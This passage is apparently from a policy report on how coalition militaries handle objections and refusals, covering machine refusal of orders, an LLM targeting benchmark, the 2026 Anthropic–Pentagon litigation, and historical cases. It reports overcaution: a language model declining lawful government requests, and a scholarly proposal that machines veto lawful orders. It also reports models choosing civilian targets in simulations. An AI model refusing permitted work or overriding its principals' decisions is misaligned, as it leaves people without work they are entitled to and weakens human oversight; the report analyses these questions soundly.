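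| The service failed | A server shuts down halfway through the request | Nobody | The technicians who run the service | The organisation that runs the service |

Country A may be able to take over a strike that Country C's rule blocked, but not one that a safety limit stopped, because the same limit would apply to its jets if they carried the same bomb. If the refusal came from doubt about a picture, the staff need a better one. A failed service needs a technician and perhaps a security officer, since the enemy may have caused the failure.

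A service failure is most dangerous when nobody notices it. Suppose the policy engine, which checks proposals against national rules, crashes while the rest of the planning software keeps running. Planners see no blocked proposals and assume that no country objects. The planning software should therefore hold every proposal until the policy engine explicitly permits it.

The uncertainty threshold is one of the error tolerances that partners should declare beforehand. If it is 90 per cent only because the contractor delivered the software with that setting, no officer has chosen the threshold, and the partners should ask an officer to choose one.

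A language model's refusal is the hardest to trace. A policy engine can cite the rule it applied, but a language model's training leaves it no list of rules to cite. If the planner asks why the model declined, it will generate a reason, but that may not be the real one. The refusal message may also come from a separate safeguard instead of the model. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such safeguards around the commercial version of Claude, the language model that Maven reportedly ran. They monitor for activity that its developer, Anthropic, considers harmful, and sometimes intervene.

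### Should robots refuse?

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), the British legal scholars Grimal and Pollard argue that future machines should be able to refuse orders. They start from the rule that attackers must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. If a machine can catch a commander's mistake, they argue, using it may become one of those precautions, and the commander would have to respect its refusal.

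The proposed machine would keep checking the target and whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate. It would also look for human failings behind the order, such as revenge or self-preservation, and reject even a lawful order if it found them. To limit malfunctions, the proposal divides the work among several independent systems, each making a single determination. The proposal works through the most extreme case, an order to launch nuclear weapons.

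Letting a machine refuse orders has some merit, because it doesn't face the career damage and possible trial that a lieutenant would risk by refusing. It can also recheck a target in the last seconds before an attack, when a human reviewer has no time to open the file.

Having the machine look for human failings is the weakest part of the proposal. A platoon that calls for air support under fire is acting out of self-preservation, and nobody would want a drone to refuse for that reason. A commander can be furious with the enemy and still choose a lawful target with no civilians nearby. A better proposal would confine the machine to things it can check, such as whether anyone has entered the building since the commander gave the order.

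Coalition partners would also disagree about when a machine should refuse. Grimal and Pollard write that American soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, whereas German soldiers may also disobey orders that violate human dignity or are of no use to the service. A drone built to the German standard could refuse an order that an otherwise identical American drone would carry out, and both would be working as designed.

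Grimal and Pollard compare their idea to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when a pilot's error is about to cause a stall. They acknowledge that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. The comparison also conflates taking over the controls, as an anti-stall system does, with declining an order, which leaves people free to act without the machine. That freedom makes declining easier to defend, but if only the machine can reach the target in time, its refusal is in effect a veto.

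The main military objection is that troops cannot plan around a tool that may not work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) complains of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. He was writing about companies, but an unpredictable machine causes the same uncertainty. If a drone declined an order to defend a convoy, the troops in the convoy would learn of the drone's limits only when they needed its protection.

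This is a stronger argument against unexpected refusals than against refusal itself. Commanders already plan around the national caveats they know about, and they could do the same with a machine that stops in circumstances its makers have listed and its users have tested. In most cases of doubt, the machine should hold the action, show what it found and refer the decision to a named person. That keeps most of the benefit Grimal and Pollard want without letting software make the final decision.

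### Whether a machine can dissent

A policy engine that blocks Country C's jets only carries out an earlier decision by Country C's government. A safety limit applies a decision by engineers and the officials who certified their work. An uncertainty report means that a condition set by an officer has been met, whereas a server failure doesn't reflect anyone's decision.

A language model is a less obvious case, because nobody at the developer considered the telephone exchange. The developer trained the model to refuse certain kinds of request, and the model classed this one among them. Some would call that the model's own decision. Grimal and Pollard cite a contrary view from the legal scholar Tetyana Krupiy, that a soldier who disobeys an unlawful order must exercise agency and reason about the particular case, and that a machine in the soldier's place must do the same. Their own proposal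 assumes that future machines will be capable enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious".

A headquarters does not have to settle what a model is, because the model's warning may be true regardless. Suppose a model declines to draft the strike order and generates the sentence "The latest picture shows bedding in the basement". An analyst who looks at the picture and finds the bedding can object in his or her own name, and the commander then has someone to question. If nobody does, the log records the warning but no accountable dissent, because the commander has no objector to question.

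Busy staff may ignore such warnings, so the coalition could require a named officer to accept or reject each one.

A model's refusal does not bind a country either. If Country C supplied the model, an officer might read the refusal as Country C's red card, but only Country C's red card holder can issue one.

### Language models in simulated wars

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how the public versions of three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, chose targets in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models played rival countries and picked actions over several turns.

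Drinkall measured how often they chose civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, such as the telephone exchange, which serve both civilians and the military. He also gave strikes a simulated casualty value, which measured harm to non-combatants, and recorded its average and maximum.

All three models chose civilian targets, which breaches the legal duty to distinguish between civilian and military objects. The breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Their average casualty values were 28.4 and 17.6 respectively. Across the simulations, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a single-question test would have missed much of the problem.

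Drinkall does not claim that every choice had a right answer, or that the results predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Developers have since released several newer generations of models. But his conclusion should carry over that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept, because models given the same crises behaved so differently.

The benchmark measures which targets models choose, not how often they decline orders. A model can pick a barracks over a school without declining anything, or pick the school without warning the operator. To measure refusals, a coalition would send a mixture of lawful and unlawful requests to the exact version of the model it plans to use. It would then count the unlawful requests that the model completed and the lawful ones that it declined.

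Both counts affect how an operator should read a refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that intelligence staff make 400 requests in a day and five of them are unlawful. The model declines four of the five, along with 20 lawful requests that happen to mention killing:

```
requests declined             = 4 + 20  = 24
unlawful share of declined    = 4 / 24  = 16.7 per cent
unlawful share of all         = 5 / 400 = 1.25 per cent
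unlawful requests completed   = 5 - 4   = 1
```

A request that the model declines is about 13 times as likely to be unlawful as a request picked at random, so it is worth checking. But five out of six declined requests are lawful, so an officer who treated every refusal as a legal finding would usually be wrong. The model also completed one unlawful request, so completion does not show that a request is lawful.

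### Anthropic and the US defence department

In 2026 a dispute over the limits on military use of Claude, a language model, went before two American courts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms for the department allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

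In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its remaining restrictions. The correspondence in the Northern District of California order shows what each side wanted.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January he said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. The company also maintained that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

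The department held that a supplier should not restrict what the law allows. In a memorandum, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. According to Anthropic's undisputed account of a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation, and that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

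By then President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, so the case went to two courts.

The "approval role" is the part of the dispute closest to a red card. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If so, someone at Anthropic would have considered a particular operation and answered yes or no. The California judge found no evidence that the company had sought control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

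Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The executive's concern could have been about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object.

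On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process, and that Hegseth had misapplied a law about an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems. The department remained free to choose another supplier. It had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

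The appeals court in Washington had already declined in April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned a law that covers "any person" who might manipulate technology, whatever the motive. The majority said that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and found that the department reasonably feared more restrictions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions.

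Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the ruling turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case,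 because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The California case was also before an appeals court in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Meanwhile, the department can keep excluding Claude.

### A limit in the contract and a limit in the model

The two courts described the restrictions on Claude differently. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means, while the majority in Washington wrote of restrictions encoded in Claude. Both can be right, because a contract and a model's training restrict the model's use in different ways.

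A contractual limit is known before the operation but does not stop the software. If the department had used Claude Gov for something the contract forbade, the contract would not have triggered a message on the operator's screen. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have found out. It also could not alter or shut down a model the department had already deployed.

A model refuses during the work, without anyone at the supplier having considered the request. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court's majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a column that sides with the Pentagon, says the requests involved threat assessments, classified documents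 and intercepted material that described violence. None of these requests obviously involved surveillance of Americans or autonomous warfare.

The clearest example comes from public health. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to adapt the model to the agency's work. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent.

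An "all lawful uses" clause would therefore have solved only part of the department's problem. It would have removed the two contractual limits, but a model can still decline a lawful request that the contract permits. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers already test models before deployment, and the department could use its own tests to learn how often this happens.

In a coalition, the supplier's contract may bind people who never signed it. If Country A buys the planning software and shares it, Country B's officers may not know which uses the supplier forbids. Country A should declare those terms before the operation, as it would a national caveat. The supplier should have no say over individual strikes, because it is not a coalition member and does not answer to any member's parliament.

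### What the operator should do

Before the operation, the partners should name someone responsible for each kind of refusal who can be reached at any hour. A planner with 90 seconds has no time to telephone the developer, so the military needs its own officer who knows the language model and can contact the developer later.

When "Request not completed" appears, the planner could follow these steps:

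1. **Hold the action and save the message.** The planner should not treat the message as permission to continue, or log it as "C declined".
2. **Identify the source.** The screen should show which of the five events occurred, with the rule, limit or threshold that applied. If it does not, a technician should check the system's logs, and the entry should read "cause unknown" until someone finds out.
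3. **Notify the human owner.** For a national rule, this is the country's red card holder. For a safety limit it is the weapons safety officer, and for an uncertainty report the officer who approved the threshold. The model's military owner handles a language model's refusal, and the service desk handles a failure.
4. **Review the proposal.** Someone should check the target, the age of the evidence and the expected harm to civilians, and ask the legal adviser if anything suggests that the strike may be unlawful.
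5. **Have a named person decide.** That person either takes up the objection or gives a reason for rejecting it. Only Country C can lift Country C's rule, and nobody in the headquarters should override a safety limit.

If the owner does not answer in time, the partners' default rule applies. If the message appears while troops are under attack, officers already authorized to defend them should be able to do so without the software.

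In the case of the telephone exchange, the planner learns that the language model declined to summarise a batch of intercepted calls. The model's owner explains that it often declines when a text describes killings, so the refusal has no bearing on whether the strike is lawful. An analyst reads the calls instead and finds one in which a caller mentions families sleeping in the basement. This gives the analyst an objection to the strike that does not depend on why the model declined.

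## What happens after someone objects

The analyst who read the intercepted calls tells the coalition's staff that families may be sleeping in the basement of the telephone exchange. The staff tell the commander and Country C's red card holder, because Country C's jets are due to bomb the building at noon tomorrow. The objection can now have six outcomes.

| Outcome | In the invented case | Who can decide it |
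|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | The exchange comes off the target list. | The coalition commander for everyone, or a country for its own forces |
| Delayed | The jets wait until a drone has looked at the building. | The coalition commander for everyone, or a country for its own forces |
| Changed | Planners cut the telephone cable outside the town instead. | The coalition commander, with new approval from each country taking part |
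| Escalated to a capital | Country C's officer asks the government at home. | Country C's red card holder |
| Reassigned | Country A's jets replace Country C's. | The coalition commander, if Country A agrees |
| Carried out over the objection | The commander decides that the caller meant another building. | The coalition commander, if no country whose forces are needed refuses |

A changed strike needs as much scrutiny as the original. If a lawyer worries about the clerks who work in the exchange by day, planners might move the attack to three in the morning, when the clerks are at home but the families are in the basement. Country C's approval of a noon strike should not carry over to the new time.

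The commander can overrule the analyst or a legal adviser because their job is to advise whoever has the authority to decide. But a commander who ignores a legal adviser's correct advice that an attack is unlawful may have to answer for the attack. A pilot who knows that the legal adviser called the attack unlawful will also find it harder to plead ignorance.

The commander cannot override Country C's red card, because Country C lent its jets without giving up the right to refuse. But the commander can ask Country C to reconsider, or ask another government to press it. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who helped lead NATO's air strikes on Yugoslavia in 1999, thought Washington should have pressed France. Tully (1999) reported for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that Short told a Senate committee that France had repeatedly vetoed targets and that this may have prolonged the campaign.

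General Wesley Clark, who commanded both NATO's and America's forces in that war, could not overrule his own country's refusals either. In the PBS interview *Retired General Wesley Clark's "Waging Modern War"*, he recalled that five or six days into the bombing, the Pentagon was rejecting targets he had requested. It later approved his Apache attack helicopters "for deployment, but not for employment", so he could have them nearby but not use them.

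### The runway at Pristina

In June 1999, after three months of bombing, NATO troops prepared to enter Kosovo under the British general Mike Jackson. A small Russian force drove in from Bosnia and reached Pristina airfield first. Russia had not told NATO that the force was coming, according to an answer by the prime minister in Hansard (1999), the British parliamentary record.

Accounts differ on which order Jackson refused. In *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps* (The Spectator, 1999), Fox describes a refusal on Friday 11 June, when Clark wanted British and French airborne troops to seize the airfield and keep the Russians out. Clark dates the refusal to Sunday 13 June, when the Russians already held the airfield and he wanted Jackson to block the runway. According to Jarvis, in *General Sir Mike Jackson*, Jackson also describes refusing to block the runway in his autobiography. Later accounts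 may have merged two disputes.

Clark's version of the Sunday shows how the objection reached national capitals:

1. At about 8.30 in the morning, Jackson told Clark that he would not take the order.
2. Clark called General Sir Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces and Jackson's superior in the national chain of command. Guthrie spoke to Jackson, then told Clark that he agreed with Jackson. He added that General Hugh Shelton, his American counterpart, did too.
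3. Clark was surprised, because he had heard that Washington supported blocking the runway and had even suggested it. He called Shelton, for whom it was about three in the morning.
4. Shelton said he and Guthrie had agreed that they did not want a confrontation, "but I do support you".
5. Clark replied, "then you've got a policy problem".

Fox adds that Clark asked for American helicopters when he realised the Europeans would not cooperate. In effect, he was trying to reassign the task to his own country. The request went to Admiral James Ellis, Jackson's immediate superior in NATO, who supported Jackson and referred the matter to Washington. Shelton and Guthrie then decided not to endorse Clark's plan, so the United States declined the task.

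Shelton's position is unclear. Clark remembered him offering support, and Fox reports that he backed Jackson, but in September Shelton told a Senate committee that he found Jackson's actions "troubling". The Independent's *General Jackson refused orders* reported that both generals sought political backing and only Jackson received it. The Irish Times' *'Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions* quotes a Downing Street spokesman who admitted only to "discussions" between the two generals.

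Jackson was both Clark's subordinate in NATO and a British officer under Guthrie. When he first refused on the Sunday, he was defying his NATO commander. Once Guthrie agreed with him, the refusal became Britain's, and Clark had no authority over Britain. If Guthrie had sided with Clark, Jackson would have been disobeying both superiors by continuing to refuse.

Fox argues that Jackson "did not exactly refuse the order" and was passing on red cards from the French, the Americans and finally the British. NATO's commanders had operational control for a mission that their governments had approved, and Fox considers a move against Russian troops a different mission. Clark said he lost because most of the ground troops at risk were British, so Britain "actually set the policies".

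The order may also have changed as it passed down the chain of command. The singer James Blunt, then a young officer at the front of the column, recalled hearing words such as "destroy" over the radio and said his unit queried the instruction. According to *How James Blunt saved us from World War 3*, Jackson then suggested encircling the airfield instead. Clark speaks only of blocking the runway, so if he and Blunt both remember correctly, the troops received a more violent order than Clark gave.

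On 14 June the British government told parliament that a couple of hundred Russians had not interfered with the arrival of 14,000 NATO troops, according to Hansard. Two days later, Jackson had 15,000 litres of bottled water sent to the Russians, according to another answer in Hansard. The Russians stayed until July 2003. Nobody can know whether they would have fired, but Brigadier Adrian Freer, who held talks with them at the airfield, still thought 25 years later that a fight would have been "a disaster". He told Prishtina Insight, in *British Brigadier Recalls 'World War Three' Moment in Kosovo*, that the Russian force was small but well armed.

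### When a soldier must refuse

Jackson could ask the head of his country's armed forces for support, but a pilot who doubts an order usually has to decide alone. The law gives the pilot two duties that can conflict. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and in Britain disobeying one can bring up to ten years in prison. But every combatant also has a customary duty to disobey a "manifestly unlawful" order, as Grimal and Pollard explain. The term covers crimes that a person of ordinary understanding would recognise immediately, such as shooting prisoners.

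Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers people who obeyed. Someone who commits a crime under orders remains responsible unless three conditions are all met:

1. The person had a legal obligation to obey.
2. The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

The article adds that orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is mainly available to people accused of war crimes. Grimal and Pollard describe some national courts that always accept superior orders as a defence, some that ask whether the soldier believed the order was lawful, and some that ask whether that belief was reasonable.

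Article 33 does not protect a soldier who refuses an order. A 1973 draft of Additional Protocol I, a treaty on protecting civilians in war, would have forbidden governments to punish anyone for refusing an order to commit a grave breach of the rules, but the provision did not get the two-thirds majority it needed. The table shows roughly how this affects a pilot who refuses.

| The order | If the pilot obeys | If the pilot refuses |
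|---|---|---|
| Lawful | The pilot commits no crime. | The pilot may go to prison. |
| Unlawful, but not manifestly | The pilot may have a defence if he or she did not know. | The pilot may be right but have to prove it to a military court. |
| Manifestly unlawful | The pilot has no defence under Article 33. | The pilot has done his or her duty. |

A machine's recommendation will usually put the pilot in the middle row. An order to shoot prisoners is criminal on its face, but an order to "strike the building at these coordinates" could be lawful or criminal depending on who is inside. The pilot may know only that the software marked the building as a headquarters with a confidence score of 0.94. At Minab, the targeting database listed the school as a military facility, so an order based on that entry would have looked like any other.

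A low score from the software would not make the order manifestly unlawful. No rule sets a cutoff between an acceptable score and a criminal one, and an ordinary person cannot judge a figure such as 0.94 or 0.60 without knowing what the software measured. Sometimes the machine's mistake is obvious, as when the screen shows "missile launcher" and the aircraft's camera shows a playground. But the pilot can notice that only if the system sends the picture along with the label.

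Software can also weaken a pilot's defence. If it displays "possible civilians in basement" and the pilot dismisses the message, a court may doubt the pilot's claim not to have known about them.

In most doubtful cases, the pilot should not have to decide whether the commander is committing a crime. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires stopping an attack that would cause excessive harm, so a pilot who sees people entering the exchange can hold fire and report it without accusing anyone.

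### Feeling responsible under orders

A duty to refuse is of little use if people stop feeling that their actions are their own. *Military leadership* (Demont-Biaggi, 2020), an essay from the Swiss military academy, applies the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on how decent people excuse themselves for doing harm. One way is to divide a task into pieces so small that nobody feels responsible for the whole. When a computer system causes harm, its operators may blame whoever decided to use it, who may blame the people who set it up. Those people may blame the programmers, the programmers may blame the engineers, and the engineers may say that it all depends on how people use the system.

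The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues looked for a related effect in 2016. Volunteers in pairs took turns earning money by pressing a key that fined their partner or gave them a painful electric shock. Sometimes they chose freely whether to press it, and sometimes the experimenter ordered them to. A tone followed each key press after a short delay, and the volunteers estimated the delay. People usually perceive a shorter delay when they feel that they caused the sound, so the researchers could look for a change in the volunteers' sense of agency without asking how responsible they felt, which people might answer in a way that flatters themselves.

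Volunteers acting under orders perceived a longer delay between their action and its outcome than those who freely chose to cause the same harm. Brain recordings also showed a weaker response to the outcome. Both results suggest an order makes an action feel somewhat less like one's own.

In 2020 Caspar and other colleagues used a similar task to compare junior officer cadets, senior officer cadets and privates. Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to reduce the sense of agency even when participants could choose freely, but the more fully trained officers had a stronger one. Training may explain the difference, but the researchers compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through their careers. Cadets with a weak sense of agency might have left before their final year.

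These experiments used shocks in a laboratory, where participants faced no enemy and no risk of prison for refusing. Estimates of a delay are an indirect measure, and a person who feels less like the author of an action might still refuse an unlawful order. The orders came from a person, so the results do not show how people respond to a machine's recommendation. The Belgian drone experiment by Salatino and colleagues comes closer to testing this, and its cadets and officers felt only slightly less responsible when they worked with AI.

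### Three years to answer an objection

On 18 March 2019 an American air strike near Baghuz, in Syria, killed civilians. The U.S. Army's *Executive Summary* (2022) of a review by General Michael Garrett gives the official version. Islamic State fighters had counterattacked the Syrian Democratic Forces, America's local partner, which asked for air support. The American ground commander repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians in the area and authorised the strikes.

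Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer, believed he had witnessed a possible war crime. He repeatedly asked his superiors and military investigators to look into it, according to *Classified 2019 U.S. Airstrike in Syria Killed Dozens of Innocent Civilians* (2021), a summary of a New York Times investigation in the student newspaper The Promethean. The Times found that only the unit that had ordered the strike investigated it immediately, and that the unit concluded the strike was lawful.

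On 5 August, 140 days after the strike, someone filed a complaint through the Defense Department inspector general's hotline, which officials later closed as unsubstantiated. Eugene Tate, an evaluator in the inspector general's office who had tried to investigate, said he saw senior officials trying to bury reports of the bombing, according to *US Military Clears Itself of Blame in Syria Strike* (2022). Central Command first publicly acknowledged the strike more than two years after it happened, after the Times sent Central Command its findings, according to Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*. On 29 November 2021 the defence secretary asked Garrett to review the case.

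Garrett's committee of 20 studied 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. He found that the commander had broken neither the rules of engagement nor the law of war. Some of the commander's data was "not fully accurate", but Garrett held that a commander is legally judged by what he could reasonably conclude from the information he had at the time. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, Korsak, now retired, has since called data quality, validation and human oversight essential for autonomous weapons.

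Garrett also found that the first review of the civilian casualties and a formal investigation had both missed their deadlines. Nobody had completed the steps to close the case and include it in reports to Congress. He found no evidence that these lapses were intended to hide the strike. He agreed that the hotline complaint was unsubstantiated and said some of its claims rested on inaccurate or false information. The case was still open when he signed the summary in May 2022.

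The public summary gives no casualty figures. Middle East Eye's *US* reports that the review counted 52 enemy fighters killed, one of them a child, as well as four civilians killed and 15 wounded. An initial battle assessment had put the dead at about 70, according to Common Dreams (2022). The Pentagon did not publish the full review with the summary, although CIVIC (2022), a group that works to protect civilians in war, asked it to. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2022) said the case showed "fundamental and ongoing flaws" in how the military accounts for civilian harm.

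Tate and Garrett disagree on whether the military listened. Garrett wrote that an allegation of civilian casualties immediately followed the strikes and that the investigation process began. He called the reporting delayed, but Tate, speaking for himself and others who had worked on the case, said, "We believe there was no reporting."

Korsak could object under his own name, give his grounds, and take the objection to his superiors and to investigators. But the military did not answer publicly until more than three years after the strike, and then only because a newspaper had investigated. If Garrett is right that the strike was lawful, a prompt and detailed answer would have spared the military years of suspicion. If he is wrong, the delay let a serious violation go uncorrected.

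The unit that ordered a strike should not be the only one to answer an objection to it, even though Garrett saw no inherent conflict of interest in how the military investigates civilian casualties. A coalition could send such objections to an officer from another country or command, who would have to answer in writing by a deadline. The answer would come too late for anyone the strike had killed, but it might prevent the same mistake in the next strike.

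### Obedience and unity

Senator John Warner chaired the committee that questioned Shelton after Pristina. He complained that an effective military could not have "second-guessing at every level of command". A battalion can't cross a river if each company debates the plan first. Obedience also protects subordinates, who can usually trust that someone with more information has weighed the risks and will answer for the result.

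Demont-Biaggi argues that dissent can make a military more effective. People in close-knit groups tend to overrate their own judgement and morality, and a dissenter can make them reconsider. Demont-Biaggi distinguishes "cued" dissent, which comes from sincerely held values, from "prompted" dissent, which comes from something else, such as blackmail, and says leaders should encourage the first kind and use their experience to recognise it. That will be difficult in a coalition headquarters, where staff may have known each other for only a week. It would be easier to judge the objection than the motive, because anyone can check a factual claim, such as whether there is bedding in the basement.

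Demont-Biaggi responds to the worry that dissent weakens a leader's control by arguing that leaders in combat seldom have full control anyway. That is true, but a commander who has lost some control may be more anxious to keep the rest. The essay is also a philosophical argument and does not measure whether units that tolerate dissent make better decisions.

Soldiers can probably discuss an order most easily after carrying it out, but by then the harm has been done. Commanders are unlikely to listen during battle. A soldier has a better chance of starting a discussion while the commander is explaining the mission, so the commander should ask for objections before deciding. After that, subordinates should carry out the decision unless it is unlawful or they learn something new, such as that families have moved into the target.

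Demont-Biaggi also allows for soldiers who quietly ignore or sabotage a wicked order. A soldier with no safe way to object may have little choice, but covert disobedience works badly in a coalition. If Country C's pilot misses the exchange on purpose, the commander will assume bad luck and send another jet. If the pilot had refused openly, the commander would at least have known that something was wrong.

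A commander may also have to accept refusals to keep an alliance together, because an ally that can refuse one mission is more likely to stay for the others. In Frontline's *General Wesley Clark*, Clark said he had never thought it made sense to "shatter NATO in order to drop a few more bombs".

### Giving the strike to another country

Reassignment reconciles these demands more neatly than any other outcome. Country C's jets stay out, Country A's jets bomb the exchange, and neither government has to give way. The alternative, letting one country's refusal stop everybody, can cause a lot of resentment, as Short's complaint about France shows.

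Reassigning the strike settles who will carry it out, but may not resolve the objection. If Country C refused because of the families in the basement, those families will still be there when Country A's jets arrive. Country C may even continue to provide tanker aircraft to refuel those jets, which leaves open whether it shares legal responsibility for the strike.

Passing a target from one country to the next also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose that a coalition has 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and that any country's reviewers reject 80 per cent of the wrong targets and 10 per cent of the sound ones. If a single country decides, 20 wrong targets get through. Now suppose the commander offers each refused target to a second country and then a third, without saying why the others refused. If each country judges independently, the chance that at least one accepts a wrong target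 is:

```
1 - (0.8 x 0.8 x 0.8) = 0.488
```

Attaching the reasons for earlier refusals would help. Suppose reviewers who see these reasons reject 95 per cent of the wrong targets, but also become more cautious and reject 20 per cent of the sound ones.

| Procedure | Wrong targets struck, out of 100 | Sound targets struck, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One country decides | 20 | 810 |
| Up to three countries, without reasons | 49 | 899 |
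| Up to three countries, with reasons | 28 | 896 |

In this invented example, reassigning refused targets without passing on the reasons for refusal gains 89 sound targets but also lets through 29 more wrong ones. If the reasons are passed on, the coalition keeps almost all of the gain and adds only eight wrong targets. Real reviewers would not judge independently if they all read the same file, so fewer wrong targets would get through on the second or third offer, but the extra reviews would also add less protection than they seem to.

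Reassignment can also change how countries behave. Country C's government may refuse a strike more readily if it knows Country A will carry it out, because it can tell its voters it stayed out and still benefit. Country A may come to resent this, or stop taking Country C's objections seriously. The country with the loosest rules ends up with the targets that troubled everyone else. When software matches targets to countries, as with the 15 targets that two countries excluded, nobody may notice this happening.

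If an objection would apply no matter which country carried out the strike, the commander should hold the strike until a named person has answered it. The answer should go to the next country's red card holder along with the target. When troops are under fire, there may be time to pass on only one sentence, such as "Country C thinks there are families in the basement," which takes about three seconds to say.

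## Recording objections and testing the procedure

The coalition needs a written record of every objection. A spoken warning about families in the basement may be enough to stop Country A's jets, but if it isn't, an investigator will later want to know who gave the warning, who heard it and why the strike went ahead.

### An objection record with ten fields

In this version of the invented case, Lieutenant Holt, an analyst, objects at 10.10 on the morning of the strike. Colonel Reed, who decides on the commander's behalf, overrules her. Country C's red card holder does not refuse, the jets bomb the telephone exchange at noon, and rescuers find bodies in the basement. The table shows each field of the record and what an investigator could not answer without it.

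| Field | Entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Lieutenant Holt | Who can explain what the caller said? |
| Capacity | Analyst on the coalition's staff, not speaking for Country B | Did a country refuse, or did one analyst raise a doubt? |
| Objection category | Doubtful intelligence, whichever country carries out the strike | Did the problem concern only Country C? |
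| Free text | "A caller mentions families sleeping in the basement. The file lists no residents." | What was the doubt, and could anyone have checked it? |
| Information displayed | On Reed's screen, Monday's picture and an estimate of two civilian deaths, with the transcript of the call unopened | Had Reed read the call before deciding what it meant? |
| System and data version | Planning software 4.2, target database as of 6 a.m. | Did the database list no residents that morning, or did someone change it later? |
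| Time available | 90 minutes, until the jets left at 11.40 | Was there time to send a drone to look? |
| Default rule | The strike waits if nobody answers | Could the strike have gone ahead without a decision? |
| Outcome | Carried out at noon, unchanged | Did the objection delay or alter the attack? |
| Overruled by, and reason | Colonel Reed: "The caller means the hotel next door." | Who decided to go ahead, and why? |

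The investigator can recover some missing fields from other sources. Flight logs show when the bombs fell, and the partners' written agreement contains the default rule. It is much harder to recover what Reed saw and why Reed overruled Holt, because that information may exist only in Reed's memory, which may have changed since Reed learned about the bodies.

The software should save an image of each person's screen when they object or decide. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that decision-support systems tailor information to each user and let users build their own displays. Holt and Reed could therefore work from the same target database and see different things, and a saved copy of that database would not show what was on Reed's screen.

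### Why a log is not enough

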